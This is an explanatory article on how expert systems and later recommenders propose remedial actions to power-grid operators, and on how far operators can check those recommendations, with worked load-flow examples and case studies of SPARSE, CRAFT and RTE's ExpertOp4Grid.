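# Expert systems that recommend remedial actions to power-grid operators: their explanations, and whether operators can check them

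## What a grid operator decides, and what it means to check a recommendation

A high-voltage transmission grid carries electricity from power stations and wind farms to cities and heavy industry. The company that runs the grid is called a transmission system operator (TSO). The operator is a person in the TSO's control room who watches the flows and has to act when a line carries too much power, or would carry too much after a fault elsewhere. A remedial action is any change the operator makes to remove or prevent such an overload.

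Since the 1980s, engineers have written recommenders, programs that propose remedial actions and leave the decision to the operator. The earliest applied hand-written rules. Later ones search through switching options, learn by trial and error in a simulated grid, or use a language model to plan and explain. Most display an explanation with the recommendation, such as the rule that applied, a map of the resulting power flows, a list of alternatives, or a paragraph of text.

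An explanation can lead an operator to accept good advice they would otherwise refuse, but a persuasive display can also lead them to accept bad advice. The harder test of these systems is therefore which bad recommendations an operator could catch from what is on the screen. Applying that test requires a little grid physics.

### Limits, load flow and the N-1 rule

Every line has a thermal limit, the flow above which it overheats. The line's loading is its flow divided by that limit, and above 100% the line is overloaded. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) names two further constraints on a grid's state: voltages must stay in range, and the grid must be N-1 secure, meaning that it would stay within limits after losing any single element.

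Power flows depend on how the grid is connected and where power is generated and used, so operators cannot send power down a line of their choosing. Engineers calculate the flows using a method called load flow. The full version, AC load flow, solves non-linear equations for both voltages and flows. DC load flow is a linear approximation that ignores voltage differences. It is orders of magnitude faster, which suits a program that has to try thousands of options.

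Take a grid with two lines. A transfer of 300 MW runs from a region with surplus generation to a city, over a north line and a south line in parallel. Reactance, a line's opposition to alternating current, is 1 for the north line and 2 for the south line. In the DC approximation the flow divides in inverse proportion to reactance:

north flow = 300 × 2 / (1 + 2) = 200 MW

south flow = 300 × 1 / (1 + 2) = 100 MW

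If the north line has a limit of 180 MW, its loading is 200/180, or 111%. The operator can respond with redispatch, lowering generation in the surplus region by 30 MW and raising it near the city by the same amount. The transfer falls to 270 MW, and the north line carries two thirds of that, or 180 MW. Removing the 20 MW overload takes 30 MW of redispatch because only two thirds of the reduction comes off the north line, and the rest comes off the south line.

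If the south line then fails, all 270 MW moves to the north line and its loading jumps to 150%, compared with 167% without the redispatch. The grid was within limits but one fault away from a serious overload. For the north line to stay within its limit after that fault with no further action, the transfer would have to be 180 MW from the start. That requires a cut of 120 MW, four times as large as the redispatch. If the north line failed instead, the south line would carry the whole transfer, so its limit matters too.

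*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) requires each TSO to run this kind of test at least once every 15 minutes, for a list of possible faults called contingencies. Under the regulation, a grid is in its normal state if it would stay within limits after each of them, "taking into account the effect of the available remedial actions". Because available remedial actions count, the operator has a choice. In the example, the operator can cut 120 MW now, or cut 30 MW now and be ready to cut another 90 MW as soon as the south line fails. The second option is acceptable only if the north line can bear 150% loading until the second cut is complete.

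Redispatch costs money. German congestion management cost €3.3 billion in 2023 and €2.9 billion in 2024, according to figures collected in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026). The cheap alternative is a topological action, which changes how lines and busbars connect and leaves generation alone. A busbar is the conductor inside a substation where lines meet, and operators can split a substation's busbars into two electrically separate groups. *Power Grid Topology Control* (Han, Xu and Hill, 2026) notes that this switching uses circuit breakers the grid already has, many of which can operate tens of thousands of times. It presents as a further advantage that a change of topology acts across the whole network, while a change of generation is more local. But this wider reach also makes the effect harder to foresee without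 a computer.

In the two-line grid, opening either line makes things worse. But if a third line, also with reactance 2, is available and open between the same two places, closing it splits the 300 MW into 150, 75 and 75. The north line's loading drops to 83% at no cost, though losing one of the two weaker lines would raise it back to 111%. Combining the switching with the 30 MW redispatch lowers the north line's loading to 75%, and to exactly 100% after that loss. If each weaker line can carry 135 MW, the grid also survives the loss of the north line, so it is N-1 secure with a quarter of the redispatch that the two-line solution needed.

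### How operators look for an action today

Finding that combination takes a moment with three lines. On a real grid, operators do it mostly by hand. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), a proposal from the French TSO RTE, describes operators drawing mainly on experience to think of a possible remedial action, trying it in a simulation tool, looking at the result and trying another. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022), from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, describes a similar process in which operators use predetermined procedures as well as experience.

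In the day-ahead planning that Westerbeck and his co-authors study, the manual search for topological actions takes around 45 minutes in Germany, and Belgian operators aim for under 30. The planners check candidate actions with AC load flow calculations. Westerbeck and his co-authors estimate that an automated search has to finish within 15 minutes to leave the planners time to review its results.

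Trying one change at a time can also miss the answer. On one of the two European grids in that study, adding up every line's overload in its worst contingency gave a total of 1,269 MW. No single substation split or line disconnection helped, but two splits, or one split with two disconnections, cut the total to about 160 MW. Experience is also a weaker guide than it was. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* (2026) observes that wind and solar output can produce flow patterns quite unlike those operators have seen before.

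An action that works in the simulator may still not be the right one. Marot and colleagues describe an operator at 7:00 in the morning with two forecast problems. A fault around 9:00 would overload lines in one area, and three actions are available if it happens. A fault around 8:30 in another area has only one remedy, which the operator must start within a couple of minutes or give up. The forecast may be wrong, and the early action may weaken the neighbouring area, where a new outage may not yet be in the simulation. EU rules also require TSOs to prefer effective and economical actions, to activate them as close to real time as possible, and to weigh the risk that the switching itself fails or causes a short circuit. A recommender takes over part of this work, but the operator still does the rest and must also judge the recommender's output.

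### What can stand beside a recommendation

Suppose a recommender looks at the two-line grid and proposes the 30 MW redispatch. Its display could contain any of four things.

The program could give the *reason for the choice*, for example that the north line is overloaded and carries two thirds of the surplus region's exports. An operator can use this to check whether the program has addressed the right problem. The action can still fail when the reason is sound, because the reason doesn't include how much redispatch is enough. If the program is a learned model whose workings nobody can read, the reason is often a post-hoc explanation, computed after the model has chosen the action, so the operator has to question the explanation as well as the action.

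A display of *predicted consequences* would show the north line at 180 MW and the south line at 90 MW. A good display would also show the north line at 150% loading after the loss of the south line. The operator can test these claims about the grid in a simulator.

A *comparison with alternatives* would show the 30 MW redispatch beside the 120 MW one, and beside the switching option if the program can find it. Such a comparison often matters more than any score. On the other grid that Westerbeck and colleagues studied, the best solution left 905 MW of overloads and needed two splits and two disconnections, while another left 918 MW with the two disconnections alone. The 13 MW difference is barely larger than an ordinary forecast error, and the researchers expect that operators would choose the simpler solution. Operators can make that choice only if the program shows them both solutions.

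Lastly, the display could show a *statement of confidence*, such as the share of forecast scenarios in which the north line stays within its limit. The operator can use that number to judge how much care to take, but to know where to look, the operator also needs the cause of the doubt, such as a stale measurement or a volatile wind forecast.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the recommendation. In the paper's example, a program reports that there is a way through a maze. Given only that report, a person must either trust it blindly or solve the maze. If the program also draws the path, anyone can trace it and see whether it crosses a wall. Highlighting the parts of the maze that most influenced the program would not let anyone check its answer.

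On this argument, power grids look promising, because finding a good topology is very hard but simulating a given one is easy, just as a path through a maze is hard to find but easy to check. However, a clean simulation of one remedial action is no evidence that the action is the best one available. More seriously, the operator checks the recommendation against a computer model of the grid, usually the same one the recommender used, whereas a person checks a path through a maze against the maze itself.

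### Where bad recommendations come from

A bad recommendation is one that would fail, cause another violation, break a constraint that the recommender ignores, or be clearly worse than an available alternative. It can arise in four ways, some of which are much easier for an operator to notice than others.

A recommendation can be wrong because its input data or forecast is wrong. Suppose the recommender uses a transfer of 300 MW when the true figure is 320 MW. It recommends a cut of 30 MW, and the display shows that the north line will then carry 180 MW, or 100% of its limit. In fact the cut leaves a transfer of 290 MW, so the line carries 193 MW and its loading is 107%. A careful operator enters the redispatch in the simulator and runs the load flow. The simulator takes the same 300 MW from the same database, subtracts 30, multiplies by two thirds and also returns 180 MW. This agreement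 is evidence that the recommender calculated correctly, but not that the transfer is 300 MW.

Information from outside the loop could expose the error, such as a live meter reading, a second forecast, a phone call to a power station, or the operator's knowledge that a line went out for maintenance this morning and the database has not been updated. Rerunning the simulation with different inputs would also help. It would show that the redispatch leaves the north line with no margin, so one extra megawatt would overload it. The operator still wouldn't know that the forecast is wrong, but would know that an error in it would matter.

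**The grid model may be inaccurate.** Suppose the transfer really is 300 MW, but the south line's true reactance is 2.5 where the model has 2. After the 30 MW cut, the north line carries 270 × 2.5/3.5, again 193 MW, so the meter would show the same overload as before, from a different cause. A rerun in the same model would miss this error too, but designers can build in a rerun in a better model, which would catch it. Westerbeck and colleagues search with DC load flow, then put the promising candidates through a full AC calculation. On one of their grids only 16.9% of the candidates passed, so an operator who accepted recommendations straight from the DC stage would have accepted mostly bad ones. About a quarter failed because the AC calculation showed worse overloads, or more overloaded lines, than the DC calculation had predicted. For many others the AC calculation did not converge, which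 they suspect often indicates a voltage collapse.

**An omitted constraint.** A recommender that looks only at present flows will propose the 30 MW redispatch and report success, even though losing the south line would then load the north line to 150%. Omissions in real tools are less obvious. The Elia Group tool that Westerbeck and colleagues describe, which planners at two European TSOs were evaluating in May 2026, skips short-circuit and dynamic-stability calculations because they take too long, and leaves operators to run them where necessary. A recommender based purely on DC load flow cannot warn of a voltage problem. *Grid Topology Optimization for Congestion Management Under High Renewable Penetrations* lists gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power (the part of alternating-current power that sustains voltages and does no net work) among the factors behind the Iberian blackout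 of 28 April 2025. An operator can catch an omission by running the missing study, but only if they know it is missing, and a display of consequences usually lists only what the program calculated.

**An incomplete search.** A program that considers only redispatch will recommend the 120 MW cut for N-1 security, and every simulation will confirm that the cut works. The recommendation is still bad, because closing the third line would have saved 90 MW of redispatch. An operator can discover this only by comparing the cut with an alternative. On real grids, some incompleteness is almost unavoidable. With at most three substation changes and two disconnections, the larger grid in the Elia Group study has about 10^19 candidate topologies, and a three-minute run evaluated 768,064. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (2026) achieves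 a complete search for day-ahead planning on data from the Dutch TSO TenneT, but the search is complete only for a stated DC model of thermal limits and a fixed set of permitted topologies. The other three sources of error are therefore still possible.

### Why acceptance and trust do not measure checking

An operator can accept a bad recommendation, which is over-reliance, or reject a good one, which is under-reliance. One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Lack of time or of the right data also causes it. Marot and colleagues worry that operators who rely on persuasive recommendations may gradually lose the knowledge of their grid that they would need when the system fails.

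Developers often report how often users accept the advice, how often the final decision is right, and how much users say they trust the system. None of these figures shows whether users catch errors. Suppose users see 100 recommendations, 90 good and 10 bad, on each of two display designs. Suppose also that rejecting a good recommendation does 1 unit of harm and accepting a bad one does 20.

| | Accept everything | Design A | Design B |
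|---|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted (of 90) | 90 | 88 | 80 |
| Bad recommendations accepted (of 10) | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 97% | 83% |
| Right decisions | 90 | 89 | 87 |
| Cost | 200 | 182 | 70 |

Design A beats design B on acceptance and on right decisions, but costs more than twice as much. Operators using design A caught one in ten bad recommendations. An operator who accepts every recommendation without checking it scores higher on both measures than operators using either design, because when most recommendations are good, accepting them all is usually right.

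The factor of 20 is an assumption, but design B is better for any factor above 1.33. Design A's loss is 2 + 9*r* and design B's is 10 + 3*r*, where *r* is the loss from accepting a bad recommendation relative to rejecting a good one. The ratio is unlikely to be as low as 1.33 in any control room, because a needless rejection typically leads to some extra redispatch or takes a few minutes of an operator's time, while an accepted bad switching action can overload a line.

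The acceptance rate combines how well people tell good recommendations from bad ones with how readily they accept any recommendation. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use its standard formulas. Let *H* be the share of good recommendations accepted, *F* the share of bad ones accepted, and *Z* the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity is *Z(H)* − *Z(F)*, and the criterion is −½[*Z(H)* + *Z(F)*], where a lower value means that the person demands less evidence before accepting. Design A gives a sensitivity of about 0.7 and a criterion of −1.6. Design B gives 1.7 and −0.3, so operators using it discriminate better and demand more evidence. In Benk and Miller's own experiment, on word puzzles, recommendations lowered the criterion while accuracy stayed the same, so measuring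 accuracy alone can miss the effect. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction in terms of payoffs, separating what people lose by following advice too often or too seldom from what they lose by failing to tell the cases apart.

An acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether operators can tell good recommendations from bad ones. Operators who accept 83 of the 100 recommendations may have rejected all ten bad ones and seven good ones, or accepted all ten bad ones and rejected seventeen good ones. The European Commission's regulation requires regional security coordinators, which advise several TSOs at once, to report each year how often TSOs refused their recommended remedial actions and why. The refusal figures are ambiguous in the same way, so the reasons are more informative.

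Trust scores are an even poorer measure of whether operators can check a recommendation. The questionnaire in the Pacific Northwest study asks users to rate statements about a recommender's reliability and accuracy, and the study cautions that these ratings measure perceived performance, which may differ from actual performance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, adds that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them. It also notes that accepting a good recommendation doesn't show that an operator examined it, because the operator may already have had the same idea. Many experiments therefore record each person's own decision first, then show the advice, and look at the cases where the two differ.

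That method is hard to apply in a control room because experimenters have to know which recommendations were bad. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* calls the lack of a ground truth a major challenge, since a grid problem rarely has just one acceptable solution. The study uses graded measures instead: how long the operator took, how much the operator changed, and how far the resulting grid state exceeded its limits. These measures can rank two outcomes, but to find out whether operators detect errors, experimenters also have to plant recommendations they know to be bad. The planted errors should include wrong inputs, because checking a recommendation in the operators' own simulator won't reveal them.

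## The rule-based expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s

The engineers who built the first recommenders wanted to help operators through emergencies. Wollenberg and Sakaguchi (1987), in *Artificial intelligence in power system operations*, observed that operators often reach a "cognitive barrier" when information arrives too fast, and struggle to diagnose the problem or choose the right action. Control centres already had programs for load flow and optimisation, but Wong (1990), in *Applications of artificial intelligence and expert systems in power engineering*, judged that these gave operators very limited help when something unplanned happened. Recovery from such events depended on what experienced operators knew, and expert systems were an attempt to write that knowledge down in a form a computer could apply.

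### Rules, facts and an inference engine

An expert system of this kind has a rule base, a fact base and an inference engine. The rule base holds if-then statements, many of them taken from operators. The fact base describes the current state of the grid, such as which breakers are open and what the voltages are. The inference engine is the program that applies the rules to the facts. In forward chaining, it finds a rule whose conditions all match the facts and "fires" it, adding the rule's conclusion to the fact base. That conclusion may satisfy the conditions of another rule, and the process continues until the program reaches a recommendation or has no rule left to fire. Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion and looks for rules and facts that would support it.

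The program reaches its answer by firing rules, so a list of the fired rules accurately records how it got there, whereas a post-hoc explanation may not. The rules themselves may still describe the grid incorrectly.

*Development of a knowledge based system for power system restoration* (Sakaguchi and Matsumoto, 1983) describes one of the first expert systems in power engineering. The system planned how to restore supply after a blackout, using rules that captured operators' methods. According to Wong, it first worked out which lines and busbars it could restore and which power sources were available, then reconnected one source or line at a time. At each stage, a rule ran a DC load flow calculation to check for overloaded lines.

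The program did not check voltages or stability, and it covered only subtransmission, the lines between the main grid and local distribution. Reconnecting a long, lightly loaded line can push the voltage too high, but an operator following the program's reasoning trace would have seen an overload check at every step and no indication that a voltage check was missing.

*Development of a guidance method for power system restoration* (1989), from Tokyo Electric Power and Mitsubishi Electric, describes a later prototype that let operators change the proposed plan. Wong adds that it could verify the restoration actions by simulation, so an operator who doubted a step could try another.

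### From a low voltage to a proposed action

Liu and Tomsovic (1986), in *An Expert System Assisting Decision-Making of Reactive Power/Voltage Control*, applied the same approach to voltages outside their limits. Their system could recommend switching shunt capacitors, which supply reactive power and so raise the voltage nearby. It could also recommend changing a transformer's tap, which alters the ratio between the voltages on its two sides, or changing the voltage at a generator.

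Wong describes an early version, published in 1985, with two rule bases. Twelve rules detected slight violations, suggested a control action and checked whether the controls at the affected busbar and its neighbours were enough. Another sixteen classified the problem by severity. If it was severe, the system called a linear program, a numerical method that finds the best combination of control settings within given limits. If that failed, the system recommended "nondisruptive control", presumably measures that would not cut off customers.

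The following example is invented to fit that description. A busbar's voltage is 0.94 of its nominal value, and its lower limit is 0.95. The fact base lists a capacitor bank at the busbar as available and switched off, with a stored effect of +0.015. Two rules matter:

1. If a busbar's voltage is below its limit by no more than 0.02, the violation is slight.
2. If the violation is slight, and a capacitor bank at that busbar is available, switched off and has an effect at least as large as the shortfall, propose switching it on.

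The shortfall is 0.01, so rule 1 fires and adds "the violation is slight" to the fact base. That fact meets the last condition of rule 2, which then fires and proposes the capacitor bank. The expected voltage is 0.955.

If the voltage had been 0.88, the rules would have classed the problem as severe and called the linear program. The trace would show why the system called the linear program, but not why the linear program selected one combination of capacitors, taps and generator voltages over another. So the trace fully covers the easy cases, but in the hard ones it leaves out the step that an operator would most want to question.

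### "How" and "why" queries

Many expert systems let the user question this chain. With a "how" query, the user asks how the program reached a conclusion. In the example, the program would reply that it proposed the capacitor bank by rule 2, because the bank is available, switched off and large enough and the violation is slight. If the operator then asked how the program had established that the violation was slight, it would show rule 1 and the two voltages. With a "why" query, the user traditionally asks why the program needs a piece of information. If the program requested the capacitor bank's availability, the operator could ask why, and the program would display rule 2, which it was trying to apply. Grid expert systems take most of their facts from telemetry and seldom request any from the operator, so "how" queries matter more in a control room.

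Wong does not mention an explanation facility in the voltage system, but reports that a program for diagnosing faults in turbine-generators could explain how it reached its conclusions. Vale and Moura included an explanation module in a system for Portuguese control centres, described in *An expert system with temporal reasoning for alarm processing* (1993). Explanation was still far from standard in 1999, when Malheiro, Vale and colleagues called it a neglected possibility of expert systems in *Providing explanations in a real-time expert system for control center operator assistance*. They built their explanation mechanism as a separate server so that answering queries would disturb the real-time program as little as possible.

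Operators may also have gained little from traces. In *Explanation and dialogue*, a review of explanation in expert systems generally, Gilbert concluded that edited traces help developers debug a rule base but are of limited value to most users. An operator has to decide whether an answer is wrong, while a developer who is debugging already knows that it is and wants to find the rule that produced it.

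### What a trace lets an operator check

An operator reading the capacitor trace can easily confirm that the rules apply, since 0.94 is 0.01 below 0.95. More usefully, the trace also shows the facts the rules relied on. Suppose a maintenance crew took the capacitor bank out of service this morning and nobody updated the database. A simulator using the same database would miss the error, but an operator who remembers the maintenance would see that the trace's line "the bank is available" is false. A trace can therefore be a better check for wrong input data than a simulation, provided the operator knows the relevant fact from another source.

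A rule that has gone out of date is much harder to spot. The +0.015 in the example comes from a standard approximation:

relative voltage rise ≈ *Q* / *S*

Here *Q* is the reactive power of the capacitor bank and *S* is the busbar's short-circuit power, which measures how strongly the rest of the grid resists voltage changes. With *Q* at 30 MVAr and *S* at 2,000 MVA, the rise is 0.015. If the company then builds a new line that doubles *S* to 4,000 MVA, the same bank raises the voltage by only 0.0075. The next time the voltage falls to 0.94, the system will make the same recommendation and the voltage will reach 0.9475, still below the limit. The voltage, the limit and the capacitor's status in the trace will all be correct. Only the stored effect will be wrong, and an operator will have no particular reason to doubt it because it was right for years.

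An AC load flow would expose this error, as long as somebody had added the new line to the grid model. Reading the trace and rerunning the load flow therefore catch different mistakes, and an operator is much better off with both than with either one.

Neither the trace nor the load flow will reveal a missing rule. Perhaps changing a transformer tap at the next substation would have corrected two low voltages at once, but nobody wrote a rule for it. The trace contains only rules that fired, and the load flow will confirm that the capacitor works. Wong reports that Komai and Sakaguchi had identified the problem by 1986, criticising diagnostic systems whose rule bases left out necessary knowledge or contained contradictory rules. Their remedy was to switch to a general problem-solving program whenever the rules failed to produce a diagnosis, which does not help when an incomplete set of rules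 produces a wrong one.

### SPARSE and CRAFT in the control room

SPARSE, an expert system for the Portuguese transmission grid, was running online in a control centre by 1999. It helps operators interpret the many alarms that follow a fault and restore supply afterwards. *The Verification of Temporal KBS* (Santos, Vale and colleagues, 2008) reproduces one of its rules, d3, which identifies a single-phase trip. A trip is the opening of a breaker by a protection device. The rule's main conditions are that a trip message and a breaker message arrive from the same panel of the same installation, no more than 30 time units apart. When the rule's conditions are met, SPARSE records a single-phase trip of unidentified type, marks the breaker as open and removes the two messages from the fact base.

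SPARSE also has meta-rules, which determine which rules to test and when. After a trip message arrives, one meta-rule schedules rule d1 between times 30 and 50, d2 between 31 and 51, and then d3 at 52. The delays give related messages time to arrive. SPARSE usually tests rules in order from the most specific to the most general.

If SPARSE reports an unidentified single-phase trip, an operator reading the trace can confirm that both messages arrived and that the gap between them was short enough. But the diagnosis may also depend on messages that did not arrive. If a message that d1 needed was lost on the way to the control centre, d3 could fire instead, and every condition in its trace would be true. To notice the problem, the operator would have to ask why d1 had not fired, which an ordinary "how" query doesn't show.

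The SPARSE team later moved to a different design, partly because of incomplete and incoherent data. *Decision Support System with Incomplete and Domain Incoherent Information Management* (Malheiro, Vale and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a breaker reported as opening twice with no closing in between. A rule that handles each report separately draws a valid conclusion both times, but together the reports mean that something malfunctioned or a message is missing. The newer system generates these hypotheses automatically. A prototype was already running in the Portuguese control centre.

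Engineers in the United States had made a similar addition to CRAFT, an expert system that finds the faulted section of a transmission line. Wong reports that the original CRAFT used rules from operators at the Puget Operating Centre and ran in under half a second. Marathe, Liu and colleagues (1991), in *An online operational expert system with data validation capabilities*, then added rules to detect and locate a manual switch whose recorded status was wrong after a fault. The extended system ran online. In both cases the developers had the program look for bad data, instead of relying on an operator to find it in a trace during an emergency.

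### What the developers tested

Most of the testing was of the programs. In *Development of expert systems as on-line operational aids*, Tomsovic (1987) validated the rule bases of CRAFT and the voltage system and worked out how to calculate their maximum running time. *An Electric Control Center Operator's Assistant Expert System* describes two expert systems, one for overloads and one for voltage problems, which their developers tested on a 634-bus model of an actual grid. These systems chose actions using distribution factors, which give the share of a change in generation that appears on a particular line, like the two thirds in the earlier two-line example.

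SPARSE was tested more rigorously. Its developers ran it on recorded and simulated incidents, then carried out field tests that tied up transmission lines and coordination staff. They also reported positive results from operators' use of the system. However, none of these works reports a test in which operators received recommendations the researchers knew were wrong and the researchers counted how many they rejected. Santos and colleagues define validation as showing that a system's solutions deserve about as much confidence as those of human experts. A system could meet that standard even if its users could not tell when it was wrong.

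### Why few of these systems lasted

A rule base needs maintenance for as long as people use it. New equipment and procedures can make old rules wrong, and a change to one rule can affect every chain of reasoning that uses it. Santos and colleagues say that repeating the SPARSE field tests after each update would have cost too much. Without new tests, operators who trust the system because of its original trials may be relying on rules that have since changed.

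Their alternative was VERITAS, a program that works out the possible chains of inference in a rule base and searches them for three kinds of anomaly: rules that could loop forever, rules that add nothing, and permissible inputs that lead to contradictory conclusions. The number of chains grows exponentially, and an anomaly is not always an error, so people still have to review the results. VERITAS also cannot check whether the rules match the grid, so the capacitor rules would pass all three checks even with the old value of +0.015. Santos and colleagues conclude that such tools increase users' confidence, but they report no measurement of it.

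In *SPARSE* (1998), Vale, Faria and colleagues reviewed their experience with the system of that name and listed the user interface and the means of maintaining the knowledge among the factors that decide whether a system gets used in practice. Another paper from the project, *Better KBS for real-time applications in power system control centers* (1998), noted that development took a long time and that very few systems had been deployed worldwide. In *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (2022), Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues blame control-room work culture for holding back new technology since the 1980s. These reasons are plausible, but they come from developers' experience and general observation. None of these works follows a group of systems over time to find out why operators stopped using them.

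Some of the maintenance problem comes from storing conclusions without the reasoning behind them. In *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, Fennel and Johannes proposed linking such "compiled" rules to the deeper knowledge they came from. In the capacitor example, that would mean showing the formula and the 2,000 MVA beside the +0.015, so that an operator who knew about the new line could question the figure. Better still, the program could recalculate the effect from the current grid each time. RTE's expert system takes a related approach, reasoning from a map of rerouted flows.

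## RTE's expert system, which reasons from a map of rerouted flows

RTE's operators routinely switch lines and busbars, so the company has reason to want software that helps them. *Scalable iterative algorithm for solving optimal transmission switching with de-energization*, by Jeanson, Tanneau and Tindemans, deals with RTE's 63 and 90 kV network, where operators often design the switching by hand.

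*Introducing machine learning for power system operation support* (2017) describes an attempt to train a model to imitate those operators. This required a large set of grid states, each paired with the action the operator took. RTE's records were hard to use for this because not every change of topology is a remedial action. The researchers therefore simulated the grid as if each change had not happened, and kept the changes whose absence would have caused a violation.

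The expert system needs no training data. For each overload, it calculates where the power would go if the overloaded line were disconnected, and its rules refer to patterns in the resulting map of rerouted flows. A new power line changes the map as soon as somebody adds it to the grid model, whereas an older rule base could contain outdated numbers for years. The method comes from *Expert system for topological remedial action discovery in smart grids*, a 2018 MEDPOWER conference paper that *Superposition theorem for flexible grids* (2023) cites among earlier work on switching. RTE released an implementation, ExpertOp4Grid, as open-source software with a copyright date of 2019–2020.

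### Building the map and reading it

An invented grid of five substations shows the steps. Two power stations at substation A produce 100 MW and 200 MW, and a city at substation D uses all 300 MW. One route runs from A through B and C to D, the other runs from A through E to D, and every line has a reactance of 1. The first route has three lines and the second has two, so 120 MW flows through B and C and 180 MW flows through E. The line between B and C has a limit of 110 MW, so it is loaded to 109% of its limit. The two lines through E each have a limit of 220 MW.

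The program first simulates the grid without the overloaded line. All 300 MW then goes through E, so every line on the first route loses 120 MW and both lines on the second gain 120 MW. The overflow graph shows these changes on a map of the grid. The removal is only a test, and the program does not propose it as the remedy.

Next, the program looks for patterns in the graph. The lines that lose flow along with the overloaded line form the constrained path, here A–B–C–D. The lines that pick up the flow form a parallel loop path, here A–E–D. The two paths meet at substations A and D, which makes them hubs. Switching at a hub can change how much power takes each path. B has one line in and one line out, so splitting it would either do nothing or break the path.

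Two lines and two power stations connect to A, and there are seven ways to divide them between two busbars. A substation with ten connections has 511. The program therefore uses the graph to rank the substations and their possible splits, then simulates only the highest-ranked ones. One good split at A puts the 100 MW power station on a busbar with the line to B, and the 200 MW power station on the other busbar with the line to E. The load on the line between B and C then falls to 100 MW, which is 91% of its limit. The lines through E carry 200 MW, also 91% of their limit.

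After each simulation the program gives the topology an integer score, which RTE defines as follows:

| Simulated score | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | Solves all overloads |
| 3 | Solves only the overload the user asked about |
| 2 | Partially solves that overload |
| 1 | Solves it but makes other overloads worse |
| 0 | Fails |

The split at A scores 4. Exchanging the two power stations would send 200 MW through B and C and score 0. If the line from A to E had a limit of 190 MW, the original split would still remove the overload between B and C, but it would load the line from A to E to 105% of its limit and score 1.

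### The documented case of line 9

ExpertOp4Grid's *Description* works through a run of the program on a test grid called l2rpn_2019. The grid is named after Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions for programs that control a simulated grid. At the first timestep, line 9 carries too much power between substations 4 and 5. The user enters the line's number, and the program returns a table of every topology it simulated.

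The documentation highlights three of them. The topology with a score of 4 connects two lines to busbar 1 at substation 4, which divides the flow upstream of line 9 and removes the overload. Another topology removes the overload on line 9 but overloads a different line, so it scores 1. The third leaves line 9 overloaded and scores 0.

An operator might disagree with the scale's ranking. A topology that partly relieves the line scores 2, above one that relieves it completely but slightly overloads another line. Which is better depends on how large the new overload is and how long the second line can carry it. L2RPN Baselines' *ExpertAgent*, which documents a version of the program that acts without an operator, describes a score of 1 as "not necessarily good or bad" and lets the user decide whether the agent should act on it or wait.

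Besides the score, the table gives the flow on the overloaded line before and after the action for each topology, the lines that become overloaded or more overloaded, and the change in generators' output. It also gives the gap between total demand and the power that reaches customers, so an operator can see whether a split would cut off any customers. ExpertOp4Grid recommends that users read this table even though the program also returns a list of actions ranked from best to worst. This is sensible advice because the list alone would give an operator nothing to check.

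An operator can compare two of the columns, the score that the topology received from the overflow graph before simulation and its simulated score. Where the first is high and the second is 0, the graph indicated a promising place to act but the load-flow simulation did not confirm this. An operator who sees this repeatedly in one part of the grid has reason to doubt the program's ranking there, including its decisions about which topologies not to simulate.

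However, the list of worsened lines omits lines that come close to overloading. It includes a line only if the action overloads it or worsens an existing overload, so a line whose loading rises from 70% to 99% is left out. The topology can score 4, with no worsened lines, even though a small forecast error could mean a new overload. Plots of the flows after each action would help, but ExpertOp4Grid's *Getting Started* says that the program produces them only if the user asks.

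Most of this happens at a command line, which is unsuitable for an operator handling an emergency. Code on GitHub for RTE's grid viewer provides a graphical interface for the same function, where the user picks a power line to disconnect, presses a button to run the expert system and selects an action from a table.

### A later package for possible faults

Operators spend much of their time on overloads that would occur only after a fault. *ExpertOp4Grid Recommender*, the PyPI documentation for version 0.2.1 of a newer package, describes how the same approach can handle these N-1 cases. The user gives a date, a time and the lines assumed lost. The package simulates their loss and builds an overflow graph for the overloads that result. It then loads a file of possible actions, filters them with expert rules, scores those that remain and lists the most promising.

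The package simulates each remedial action from the grid's post-fault state. A good result therefore means the action would work once the fault has happened. It doesn't show that the grid could withstand the overload until the operator had finished switching, or that taking the action in advance would be safe. An operator who wants to act before a fault needs another simulation, in which the action comes first and each possible fault follows.

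The original program moved connections between busbars. The newer one also reconnects lines, disconnects them and merges busbars, and each type of action has its own score. Two of the scores use voltage angles, which measure how far the alternating voltage at one point in the grid runs ahead of or behind the voltage elsewhere. Power tends to flow from a higher angle to a lower one.

| Action | Candidates | Score | Better if |
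|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnect a line | Open lines on a usable loop path | Size of the angle difference between the line's two ends | Lower |
| Disconnect a line | Lines on the constrained path | A curve with a peak of 1, negative outside a useful range | Higher |
| Split a substation | Hubs and substations on the constrained path | Weight × repulsion | Higher |
| Merge busbars | Substations on a loop path with at least two busbars in use | Angle of the other busbar minus angle of the busbar on the loop path | Higher |

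Reconnections and mergers must pass a further filter. The package drops a candidate as too weak to matter if the change in flow at its location on the overflow graph is less than 10% of the largest change anywhere on the graph.

The score for reconnecting a line is |θ₁ − θ₂|, the difference between the angles at its two ends. According to the documentation, a lower score is better because closing a line across a small angle difference puts less stress on the grid. But the angle difference also drives power through the closed line. In the DC approximation, halving the difference halves the power that a given line picks up, so the reconnection with the best score may provide almost no relief, and only the 10% filter guards against this.

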